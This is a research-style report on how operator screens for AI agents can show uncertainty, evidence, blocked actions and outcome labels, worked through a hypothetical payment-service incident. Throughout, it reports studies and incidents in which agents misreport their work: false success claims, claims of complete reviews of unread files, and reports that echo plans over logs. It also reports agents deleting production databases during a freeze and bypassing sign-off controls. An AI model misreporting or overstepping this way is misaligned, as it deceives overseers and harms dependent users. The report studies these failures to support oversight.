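# Interface design for exposing uncertainty, evidence and blocked actions in AI operator tools

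## The operator, the AI run and the three records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling other software over several steps. Agents now write and run code, diagnose network faults and make purchases, but a person is still responsible for what they do. That person, the operator, watches, approves or reviews the agents' work on a screen. Interface design for operator tools is the study of what to put on that screen, including how to show a result's uncertainty, the evidence for the result, and any actions that a safety check blocked.

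Agents can describe their work in the same fluent, confident prose whether an operation succeeded, failed or never took place. A screen that sets out the facts more carefully may still make no difference, because a busy operator can overlook them.

### From conversation to operation

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, nothing happens until the person acts on it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) lists four properties that separate agents from chatbots: the person hands over some of the decisions; the system acts through tools as well as producing text; it works through several steps; and someone has to supervise it, correct it and sometimes recover from what it did. Because mistakes can compound from step to step and leave real side effects, the person's main problem changes from wording a request to delegating, overseeing and intervening. The study's 31 participants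 were new to agents and used them to plan holidays and make slides, but the change is even greater for someone who runs a live system.

An operator answers for changes that other people depend on, and often arrives after the work is done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported incidents and sorts them by what broke down between the person and the system. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterwards. In another, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. While fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours, cutting off customers who had never dealt with the agent.

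Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo in such cases depends on how much the agent completes between the points where a person is involved. The organisation that deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model on the same task can leave an operator well or badly placed to follow and correct its work. In 38 of the incidents, people could not tell what the system was doing, had done or would do next. That count covers only incidents that reached the press and the incident databases, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about how common the problem is in use.

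Operators also choose to check a run only after it is well under way. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an early study by Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent tend to stop approving each action and let it run, for more than forty minutes in the longest sessions. These users also interrupt more often when something looks odd, which they can only do if the interface shows signs of the problem.

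### A run and its records

A run is one attempt by one or more agents at one assigned task, from the request to the final message. During a run, agents make tool calls. A tool call consists of a request to other software to read or change something, the request's arguments (which server, how much traffic) and the result.

Between a tool call and the live system there may stand a guardrail, a check outside the agent that can allow, block or hold an action. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents in network and IT operations, write the simplest kind as a function:

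g(a, E, Π, I) → {allow, deny}

Here *a* is the proposed action, *E* the evidence gathered so far, Π the organisation's policy and *I* the set of invariants, meaning conditions that every change must preserve. The check does not use the agent's confidence that the action is a good idea. An "allow" covers only the rules that the check models, and stale evidence or a fault in the checker can still let a harmful change through.

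A run leaves three records. The plan is the agent's statement of what it will do, and the report is its final prose account of what it did. The log is the record of tool calls and results that the surrounding software keeps. **The log is the only one of the three that the agent does not write**, although it contains arguments the agent composed. A model can write that a traffic change took place whether or not it did, whereas a sound logging system adds an entry because a call was made and a result came back.

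Bilal and colleagues give the log a formal shape, as a sequence of pairs:

E = ((τ₁, y₁), …, (τₙ, yₙ))

Each τ is a tool call with its arguments and each *y* is the output. The paper calls this an evidence trace. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents uses "trace" for the complete record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning. Here, "trace" means only the parts of the plan, log and commentary that a person gets to see. A blocked call can therefore be in the log but missing from the trace.

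Even a complete log is separate from the system it records. Anthropic distinguishes the record of an attempt from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### A slow payment service

A hypothetical incident shows how the records can differ. A payment service has become slow, and the operator on duty assigns two agents, one to diagnose the problem and one to make changes. The organisation is in a change freeze, a period when it forbids changes to live systems.

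| Step | Agent | Tool call | Result in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnosis agent | Read response times for the payment servers | Readings returned; one group of servers is slow |
| 2 | Change agent | Shift traffic to another group | Blocked by the change freeze |
| 3 | Change agent | Restart the slow servers | Timed out; no reply |

The report consists of one sentence: "Traffic has been rebalanced and the service is stabilising."

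The log contradicts the first half of that sentence, and nothing supports the second half, since neither agent took a reading after step 1. This is a false success, a report that claims completion when the state of the system shows otherwise. An operator who could see only that report would have good reason to close the incident.

Step 3 is awkward even for an operator who reads the log, because the entry is the same whether the restart request was lost or only the reply was. If the request was lost, the servers are running as before, and sending it again is sensible. If only the reply was lost, the servers have already restarted, and a second restart may interrupt them just after they have recovered. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) calls this operational ambiguity, meaning that two situations need different next steps but look identical in the interface. A stronger model may guess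 better which one occurred, but it cannot guarantee the right step in both.

The same work describes two solutions. The interface can show more evidence, such as when each server last started. Or the designers can make requests idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, by giving each one an identifier so that the servers ignore a second copy. With idempotency alone, the operator still does not know what happened but can safely try again.

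The incident is ordinary. Bilal and colleagues build their survey around a similar one, in which a service misses its response-time target after a routine software update. Their agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries and proposes a rollback or a traffic shift. It must then put any change through policy checks and a small-scale trial.

### Silence in the cockpit

Aviation faced the problem of uninformed supervisors decades earlier. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the trouble was poor feedback. Many analysts at the time instead blamed accidents on too much automation, which left pilots "out of the loop".

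In one of Norman's cases, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot kept correcting for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. For the captain, that is automation too. But a first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and somebody would have looked at the engine.

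Norman supports his claim that automation itself was not to blame with an example that involved none. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The captain rarely answered the first officer's calls, so his silence did not alarm the first officer. Norman wrote that without feedback, people may not know if the equipment has received their request, if it is carrying out the action properly, or if problems are occurring. An operator looking at the payment service has the same doubts.

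These cases from Norman's essay complicate screen design because the information was in the cockpit in all of them. The autopilot visibly turned the pilots' own control wheel, but nobody noticed. Norman took part in an informal repeat of another case, a fuel leak, in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the simulator had read the accident report and still missed the position of the wheel. Norman thought more alarms wouldn't help because crews already had too many unreliable ones. He wanted something like the continuous conversation of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it.

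The automation of 1989 lacked the intelligence to comment on its own work, but agents built on language models now comment on theirs at length. The first officer's imagined remark was useful, though, because the first officer could feel the aircraft pulling. The sentence about the payment service sounds like that kind of remark but isn't based on any observation.

### Three levels of transparency

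Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) made the demand for feedback more specific in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. They define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their three-level model adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them together and predicts what comes next.

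- Level 1 is what the system is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. In the payment incident, this includes the proposal to shift traffic.
- Level 2 is why: the reasoning, and the constraints that the agent took into account. The slow group of servers belongs here, and so does the change freeze if the agent knew of it.
- Level 3 is what the system expects: the predicted result, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in that prediction. An example would be a forecast of response times after the shift.

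The levels do not have to appear together. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Each addition gives the operator more to read, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise unless the design combines the information well. They want calibrated trust rather than simply more trust, which means the operator accepts the agent's suggestions when they are right and overrides them when they are wrong. A clear view of an unreliable agent should therefore lower trust.

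In later simulation experiments with a robotic squad member and with a planning system for unmanned vehicles, Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that operators performed better as the agents became more transparent. Participants also judged the transparent agents more trustworthy. Unlike the improvement in performance, the increase in trust is a benefit only where the agent deserved it.

The model suits an operator who is deciding whether to step in. An operator who arrives after the run depends almost entirely on one part of level 1, the current state, because they urgently need to know which attempted actions took effect.

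### Why network operators have come back to it

Network operators have built shared screens since at least 1962, when AT&T opened a control centre in New York to monitor its long-distance telephone system. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace that history to the present in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, and find that language models have advanced some parts of the job much faster than others. The models are good at interpreting requests, gathering records from scattered tools and drafting changes, but they mostly lack the authority to apply those changes. Confucius, a multi-agent system with two years of production use and more than 60 applications, still verifies a workflow before running any operation that may alter the network.

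Zhang and colleagues introduce terms for this division. A proposal artifact is an output that someone can inspect, such as a diagnosis or a draft configuration. Commit authority is the power to approve it for the live network. Governed execution is the controlled path from approval to change, including monitoring and rollback. It ends in a change record that links the request to the evidence, checks, approval, actions and observed result.

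The screen matters more under this arrangement because operators judge proposals instead of typing commands. An agent that converses well makes the work easier, but "conversational fluency does not provide accountability by itself". Zhang and colleagues ask for what they call evidence-bearing interaction, in which the interface must show which information the system used, what it assumed, which checks passed or failed, and what remains uncertain. When an agent carries out approved steps, the operator should also see any departure from the expected path. They add that when a request is ambiguous, a stricter format that a machine can check may be safer than conversation.

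In the payment incident, their requirement would link the operator's request to the readings, the proposed traffic shift, the failed check and the observed outcome. The entry for the outcome would be empty, and the operator would be far less likely to infer a recovery from that than from the agent's sentence.

Bilal and colleagues reach a similar position by asking whether safeguards have kept pace with the authority that organisations give to agents. They find that the published evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete as agents get closer to making changes. They regard fluent text as a weak test of success because the evidence about a system's condition comes from tools, and because a person must be able to review and reverse an action. They therefore give the human reviewer a bundle instead of a chat transcript, containing the proposed change,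 its preconditions, the checks, a plan for a small trial, the triggers for rollback and pointers into the log. They add that such a bundle does not ensure that the approval is a good one. Both works are surveys that argue for what the operator's screen should show, but leave whether people use that information well to be tested in experiments.

Broken down into things that a screen can display one at a time, these demands come to seven items.

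| Item | Meaning | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome status | A fixed label for how an action or run ended | Traffic shift blocked; restart unknown |
| Confidence | A stated probability that a particular claim or action is correct | A figure for the claim that one group of servers is the cause |
| Automation risk | The harm to expect if an action goes ahead without a person checking it | Payments lost if a restart interrupts them |
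| Evidence | An observation, with its source and time, for or against a claim | The response times from step 1 |
| Participating agents | The agents that took part in the run | The diagnosis agent and the change agent |
| Tool calls | Requests to read or change something, with their results | One reading and two attempted changes |
| Guardrail decision | The recorded result of a check, with the action and the rule or judge that decided | The change freeze blocked the traffic shift |

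The surrounding software can list the agents, tool calls and guardrail decisions from its own records. A confidence figure often comes from the agent itself, so it needs the same checking as the agent's report.

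## How a fluent report hides what happened

The agent's sentence about the payment service, "Traffic has been rebalanced and the service is stabilising", would have read exactly the same if the traffic shift had gone through. The argument against relying on such sentences has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The report is text that the agent generates.
2. Its wording does not depend reliably on how the operation ended.
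3. People, and AI models that judge agents' work, take confident wording as a sign of completion.
4. The report alone therefore cannot establish the outcome.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The first explains how a report's wording could fail to match the outcome, and the third explains why the mismatch can go unnoticed.

### How wording comes loose from the outcome

The first premise is true by design but proves little by itself. A night-shift engineer also writes the handover note about the night's work, and the day shift usually relies on it. A report's reliability depends on whether anything ties its wording to the facts.

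Training sometimes rewards a true report and a false one equally. In *EnvOpt* (2026), a study of training environments for agents, an agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. In two recorded attempts, it tried to use a download tray before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The agent apologised for the error in one reply, but in the other it wrote that it had delivered the clips to the tray. The scoring program gave both attempts full marks because it checked only the final state, not the log.

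Training may even favour the false report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that a grader who cannot see the whole run may rate an admission of incomplete work below a claim of completeness. They also suggest that overclaiming could arise without this pressure. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it would have earned the same reward. The two would diverge only on later tasks, where the work is long but claiming to have done it still takes little effort. They tested neither explanation, though they note that OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

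### Counting false successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents announce success in runs that failed. It used 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, retailer or telecom company. The runs covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The benchmark marked a run as failed if the final state of the database didn't match the state that the task required. Advani then searched the agent's closing message in each of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases that claimed completion ("successfully", "you're all set") and phrases that admitted failure or handed the customer over ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). A run with only the first kind of phrase counted as a false success, one with only the second kind as an honest failure, and one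 with both or neither as ambiguous. Human labels matched the phrase search on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures, but the sample excluded ambiguous runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | "Done" reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

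The three middle percentages are shares of the failed runs. An operator needs the last column more, because someone reading a report doesn't yet know whether the run failed. That column can be calculated from Advani's counts. In retail, 47% of the 895 failed runs, or about 421, were reported as successes, and another 3,134 runs did succeed. So roughly 12% of the 3,555 runs reported as successes had failed.

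This calculation assumes that every real success is stated in the closing message. If only four in five were, the retail figure would rise to about 14%. The ambiguous failures could also raise it. An operator who took all of them for successes, as well as the 421, would be wrong about 17% of the time.

The wording does carry some information. Of all retail runs, 78% succeeded, compared with about 88% of those that read as done. An admission of failure is more informative than a claim of success, since on the same assumption every run that ended with an admission had failed. The second premise is therefore true only in its cautious form, which is that wording depends on the outcome, but too loosely for anyone to close an incident on it.

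The share of failures reported as successes varies widely between models. These false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Advani read the reasoning in those runs and found arguments that the request should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

The telecom figure is the most interesting one for interface designers. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent can inspect or change the records, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer can also check the state. If the agent wrongly says the problem is fixed, the customer can object before the run ends, which may be why so few false claims reached the final message. Advani calls this an observation and does not claim a cause, because it rests on 15 false successes in a single domain that differs from the other two in many ways. In the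 payment incident, a second reading of response times could provide the same kind of check.

### Newer models and real projects

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models newer than those in Advani's study, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Each of the five jobs required an agent to review a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once, so every run was feasible. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

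A file counted as read if one line unique to it appeared in the output of a tool call. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409, which is more than the 366 runs in which they did read every file.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. These rates do not generalize to all agents' work, because the researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

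The figure for ordinary projects is lower but still high. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It finds that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

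Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often alongside work it really had done. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the previous version.

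These cases are harder to expose than the payment incident. The tests and the push both succeeded, so a screen that marked each tool call as succeeded or failed would have shown no sign of a problem. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' unprompted errors, includes a simpler example of a partly true report, in which three of five files upload and the agent reports that all five did.

### What a short report leaves out

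A report can also mislead by omission. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the plan, the log and the report across the same SWE-chat collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. To compare prose with a log, they sorted planned steps, tool calls and reported actions into six types, such as reading, writing and executing.

Their first measure, omission, is the share of the log that the report never mentions. For a log *L* and a report *R*:

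Om(L, R) = 1 − (calls in L that some claim in R matches) / (all calls in L)

Omission averaged 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report. To measure this, the researchers gave a language model only the report and had it list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that the list included. The average was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

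The coverage and recoverability figures largely measure how short the reports are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich answer the objection that summaries are meant to omit things by saying that their finding concerns how much shorter the reports are and what the shortening leaves out. The objection is stronger than that reply allows, because their method matches each claim to at most one call. The median session had 59 calls and the median report had four claims, which can cover at most 7% of the calls, however well the agent chooses them. A true sentence such as "I updated every handler" counts as one call even if it describes twenty. Recoverability has a similar limit, since a list of four actions scored against a log of 59 cannot exceed about 0.13 even if all four are right.

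Some of the evidence holds even if reports are meant to be brief. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions, so unusually large omissions are a poor warning of trouble. Brevity also doesn't excuse the agents that failed to mention unread files when Smyth and colleagues asked them directly how they had scoped a review.

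An agent's report should not make claims without evidence. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed only text searches through the test files. In another it reported pushing its changes, but the log contained no push.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not say how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check claims against the log was unreliable. The model judged the claims that simple matching rules could not classify, and they coded 99 of its decisions by hand to test it. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, and the hand coding marked 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and runs up to 1, was only 0.185. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. The researchers published the failed check and drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

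They did draw one about plans. Their repair index asks whether a report resembles the plan *P* more than it resembles the log:

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Here C(R, X) is the share of the report's steps that also appear in X in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, but only reads and edits. If it reports all three steps, the plan contains all of them and the log contains two, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

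The median index across the 2,327 sessions with all three records was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But the index rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the greatest departures, the reports resembled the plan more than the log.

Part of that rise follows from the definitions. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence of reported steps found in the plan is also in the log, so the index cannot be positive. The positive values that appear when the agent follows the plan least are the real evidence of drift, because the definitions do not force them.

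The payment report fits this pattern because the agent proposed to shift the traffic, was blocked, and then described the shift as done. The repair index would not detect this because it classifies calls only by type, so a blocked call counts the same as a completed one.

### How AI judges read a confident ending

Many organisations have a second AI model read each run and decide whether it succeeded. Advani tested how well five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could tell false successes from real ones. The test used AUROC, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

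No judge scored above 0.65 under any of five sets of instructions, which included a checklist and a requirement to go through the run turn by turn. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent never had, did not help either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.640, after Advani deleted the agent's closing message. With the message in place, the same judge scored 0.576.

Three of the judges also rated runs that ended with claims of success as much more complete than runs that ended with admissions of failure. That is partly sensible, since an admission is good evidence of failure. To test the effect of wording more directly, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of failed runs in a confident style without changing the tool calls. Two judges each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs with explicit signs of failure, or about a quarter.

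Much simpler classifiers, which weigh the words and word pairs in the closing message, did better, reaching an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks. If a person reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would catch 13%. Half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

This looks circular, because Advani used wording to identify the false successes in the first place. Removing the thirty most influential words and phrases barely changed the classifier's score, but near-synonyms remained, so this is the weakest of the study's three controls. Training on everything except the closing message lowered AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924. This is better evidence that the rest of the run also contains signs of failure, although the test was easier because the same tasks could appear in training. The classifier may still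 be partly detecting the labelling rule, which required a completion phrase in false successes but not in real ones. The counts of false successes do not depend on the classifier.

The third control used a fixed database field instead of free wording. In AppWorld, an older benchmark of everyday apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in this field. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 had "success". The models were from the GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 generation, so the rate is mainly of historical interest, but it still shows that a structured report can be as false as prose when the agent fills it in.

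AI judges have also improved. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. When told to check each claim against the records, guided by the types of error found earlier, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims rose from 80% to 93%. These results are not directly comparable with Advani's, which concern whole runs rather than single claims, but they suggest that the third premise applies to earlier judges, or to judges that haven't been told to check claims one by one.

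### What people notice

The evidence on human readers is less direct, because neither of the two findings that Smyth and colleagues cite concerns an operator reading an agent's account of its work. Hosking and colleagues found that people perceived assertive answers as more factual, though they were not. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct.

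*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is more relevant here, although it covers the work rather than reports about it. Twenty professionals completed the same data-science assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to examine the agent's output.

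Cases that people do notice are better documented. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 episodes, 23% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting by the agent. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of episodes fell.

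Only 9% of the episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. Correcting false reports therefore seems to depend heavily on a reader who doubts them. The study could not count the false reports that developers believed, which are the ones that would test the third premise.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Microsoft, asked people which failures they would expect to notice. The researchers first used 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities to build a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to agents. Its 23 categories, in seven groups, include exceeding the task's scope, bypassing a security control and running on without progress.

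One category is execution misrepresentation, in which the agent's account of its actions doesn't match what it did. This includes false claims about whether, how or in what order it acted. It is the fourth largest category, with 679 of the 6,623 failures described in the posts (10.3%). That share doesn't show how often the failure occurs, because people choose what to post, and the ranking of categories on Reddit was unrelated to what participants in the second part of the study said they had experienced.

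In that second part, 73 experienced users of agents each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected the categories they rated as more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Execution misrepresentation was among the serious and hard-to-notice failures, along with bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking.

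These ratings reflect expectations, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. The direction of influence is also unclear, since a failure may seem more severe because it would go unnoticed. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only found it plausible did. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people who missed the failure may not have known they had experienced it.

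Participants who encountered misrepresentation tended to propose checking the agent's work by hand. Other failures could prompt the same response. After an agent went beyond the scope of a requested fix, one participant made a habit of reviewing the actual code changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". The experiments on traces address whether people find errors when they read such records.

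### When two runs end with the same words

A sharp enough reader might still detect failure from the wording, as Advani's classifiers partly did. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, constructed cases in which the wording gives no sign of failure. A program took 100 correct runs of a simulated support desk and made 300 faulty copies, changing one step in each, for example by issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the copies, the final reply to the customer matched the original character for character.

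If a judge sees only the customer's request *g* and the agent's reply *a*, its verdict is a function f(g, a). When the correct run and its faulty copy share the same *g* and *a*, they must therefore get the same verdict, however capable the judge is.

A small language model that read only the request and reply could not tell runs with these faults from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

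That model was still poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some of the replies. The model always caught one of these promises, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. Someone who reads the log therefore still has to compare it with the report.

The support desk is artificial, and the injected faults differ from the mix of mistakes that a working agent makes. Finding out how often real failures and real successes end in similar words requires counts like Advani's. The logical point holds wherever this happens, as it does with the sentence about rebalanced traffic in the payment incident.

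Checking the system itself avoids the problem. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that use ordinary software, compared two ways of scoring 120 completed tasks. A program that read the application's final state agreed with human verdicts on 113, and an AI judge that examined the record of the run agreed on 95. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) similarly describes the progress messages that agents write while they work as useful for diagnosis but "unsafe as the sole authority" when the surrounding software can supply the same information from its own events.

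## Outcome status as succeeded, failed, blocked or unknown

Operators can read an outcome status such as "succeeded" or "blocked" faster than a paragraph, but it is no more reliable than the paragraph unless a rule ties it to an observation of the system. If software converted the payment agent's sentence about rebalanced traffic into a green "succeeded", the operator would still get a false report.

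### Ordered and done

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to let off rising pressure. It stuck open when it should have closed as the pressure fell, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut and did not heed other signs of trouble, so the leak went on for more than two hours.

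The Commission notes that the station installed the light after the valve stuck open in an earlier incident, about a year before the accident. Someone had therefore seen the need to show the valve's condition, but the light showed the command sent to the valve. The light was not the only cause of the accident. The Commission also criticised the operators' training and procedures, and concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency cooling water.

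An agent's log contains many entries like that light. "Restart requested" records an order, and a tool's reply of "OK" may mean only that the tool has queued the job. In the payment incident, a restart would earn the label "succeeded" only at the last of four stages. The change agent proposes the restart, the surrounding software sends the request, the tool that manages the servers accepts it, and a later reading shows that the servers started after the request went out.

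### The observation behind each label

A full set of labels has to cover these stages and the ways an action can stop short of its effect.

| Status | Meaning | Observation that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has put forward an action | A proposal, with no record of a request to the tool |
| Awaiting approval | The software is holding the action for a person's decision | An unanswered approval prompt |
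| Blocked | A guardrail kept the action from taking place | A guardrail decision that names this action |
| Declined | The model chose not to act | The agent's refusal, with no matching tool call |
| Sent | The request has left for the tool | A log entry for the request |
| Accepted | The tool has taken on the job | An acknowledgement from the tool |
| Succeeded | The intended change took effect | A later reading of the system that shows the change |
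| Failed | The change did not take effect | A reading, after the tool finished, that shows no change |
| Partly done | Some parts took effect and others did not | A separate reading for each part |
| Unknown | The change may or may not have taken effect | A request, with no observation that settles the matter |

When a tool call only reads data, its effect is the data it returns, so it has "succeeded" only if that data includes a usable value for what the agent requested.

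Operators should respond differently to "blocked" and "failed" actions. A guardrail stops a blocked action before it changes anything, and will stop the same action again until someone changes the rule or the request. A failed action passes every check but has no effect, so retrying it may work.

When a model declines, the log contains only the agent's message, with no guardrail decision or tool call. The operator can reword the request or do the job by hand, whereas the change freeze in the payment incident requires an exemption or a wait. "Awaiting approval" is a temporary status that changes to "blocked" if the approver refuses or the run ends before anyone answers, because the hold kept the action from reaching the tool.

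An error message alone does not justify the status "failed". *Callability Is Not Operability* includes tests in which a tool reports failure although the requested state already holds. An error is good evidence of failure only when the tool guarantees that the error leaves everything unchanged, as many databases do when they cancel an incomplete transaction.

"Unknown" should therefore be the default final status. If a run ends with an action still marked "sent" or "accepted", and no later reading shows what happened, the software should change the label to "unknown". Otherwise, an operator may read "sent" as "done", as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the light.

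A system may be in the right state for some reason other than the agent's action, so its state alone doesn't show that the action succeeded. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, an interface for agents that work in ordinary applications by clicking and typing. Its verifier looks for visible evidence that the agent made the change, so that an agent isn't credited with something that was already true. In the payment incident, response times might improve simply because fewer customers are buying. The improvement would support the statement that the service has recovered, but it would not show that the restart succeeded. A service start time later than the restart request would show that.

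These labels don't show whether the agent behaved correctly. *Callability Is Not Operability* scores each run separately on whether it reached the requested state and whether it followed the task's policy. An agent that stops because a record has changed or someone has withdrawn its permission misses its goal but still behaves correctly, and a screen that shows "blocked" in the same red as "failed" hides that difference.

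### A timeout after the change took effect

The restart in the payment incident timed out, and the log cannot show whether the request or only the reply was lost. "Failed" would be a guess, so the correct label is "unknown".

*Callability Is Not Operability* gives this operational ambiguity a formal definition. Let *h* and *h′* be two histories of what happened, Γ(*h*) what the interface shows after *h*, and A(*h*) the set of next steps that are safe after *h*. The interface is ambiguous when

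Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The two histories look the same, and no available step is safe in both.

The two fixes change different parts of this definition. Showing more evidence, such as each server's start time, makes Γ(*h*) and Γ(*h′*) differ, so the label can change to "succeeded" or "failed". Making requests safe to repeat puts retrying in both sets of safe steps. The label stays "unknown", but the operator can act, so a screen should show whether a retry is safe next to the label.

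The study tested both fixes on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the interface while keeping the task, the injected fault and the model the same. When a reply was lost after the change had taken effect, interfaces with safeguards such as safe retries reduced duplicate changes by 57 percentage points across 72 matched pairs of runs. In a repeat with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and the stronger ones produced none.

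Giving agents a way to check the final state reduced their incorrect final claims by 28 points across 144 pairs. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek and 35 for Qwen, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid the errors. A careful model can thus avoid incorrect claims without the check, but it still can't find out whether the servers restarted. Because the faults were injected, these figures measure how much an interface helps when such a fault occurs, not how often it occurs.

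Designers can use the same definition to test a set of labels. If one label covers two outcomes that require different next steps, operators can't tell from the label which step to take, even though the log may distinguish the outcomes.

### One success among three steps

The payment run consisted of one successful reading, one blocked change and one change with an unknown outcome. Summarizing it as "Partly done" would suggest that some of the requested work took effect, but the only confirmed success was a reading, which changed nothing. A summary should count attempted changes separately from readings. For this run, that gives "0 of 2 changes confirmed: 1 blocked, 1 unknown".

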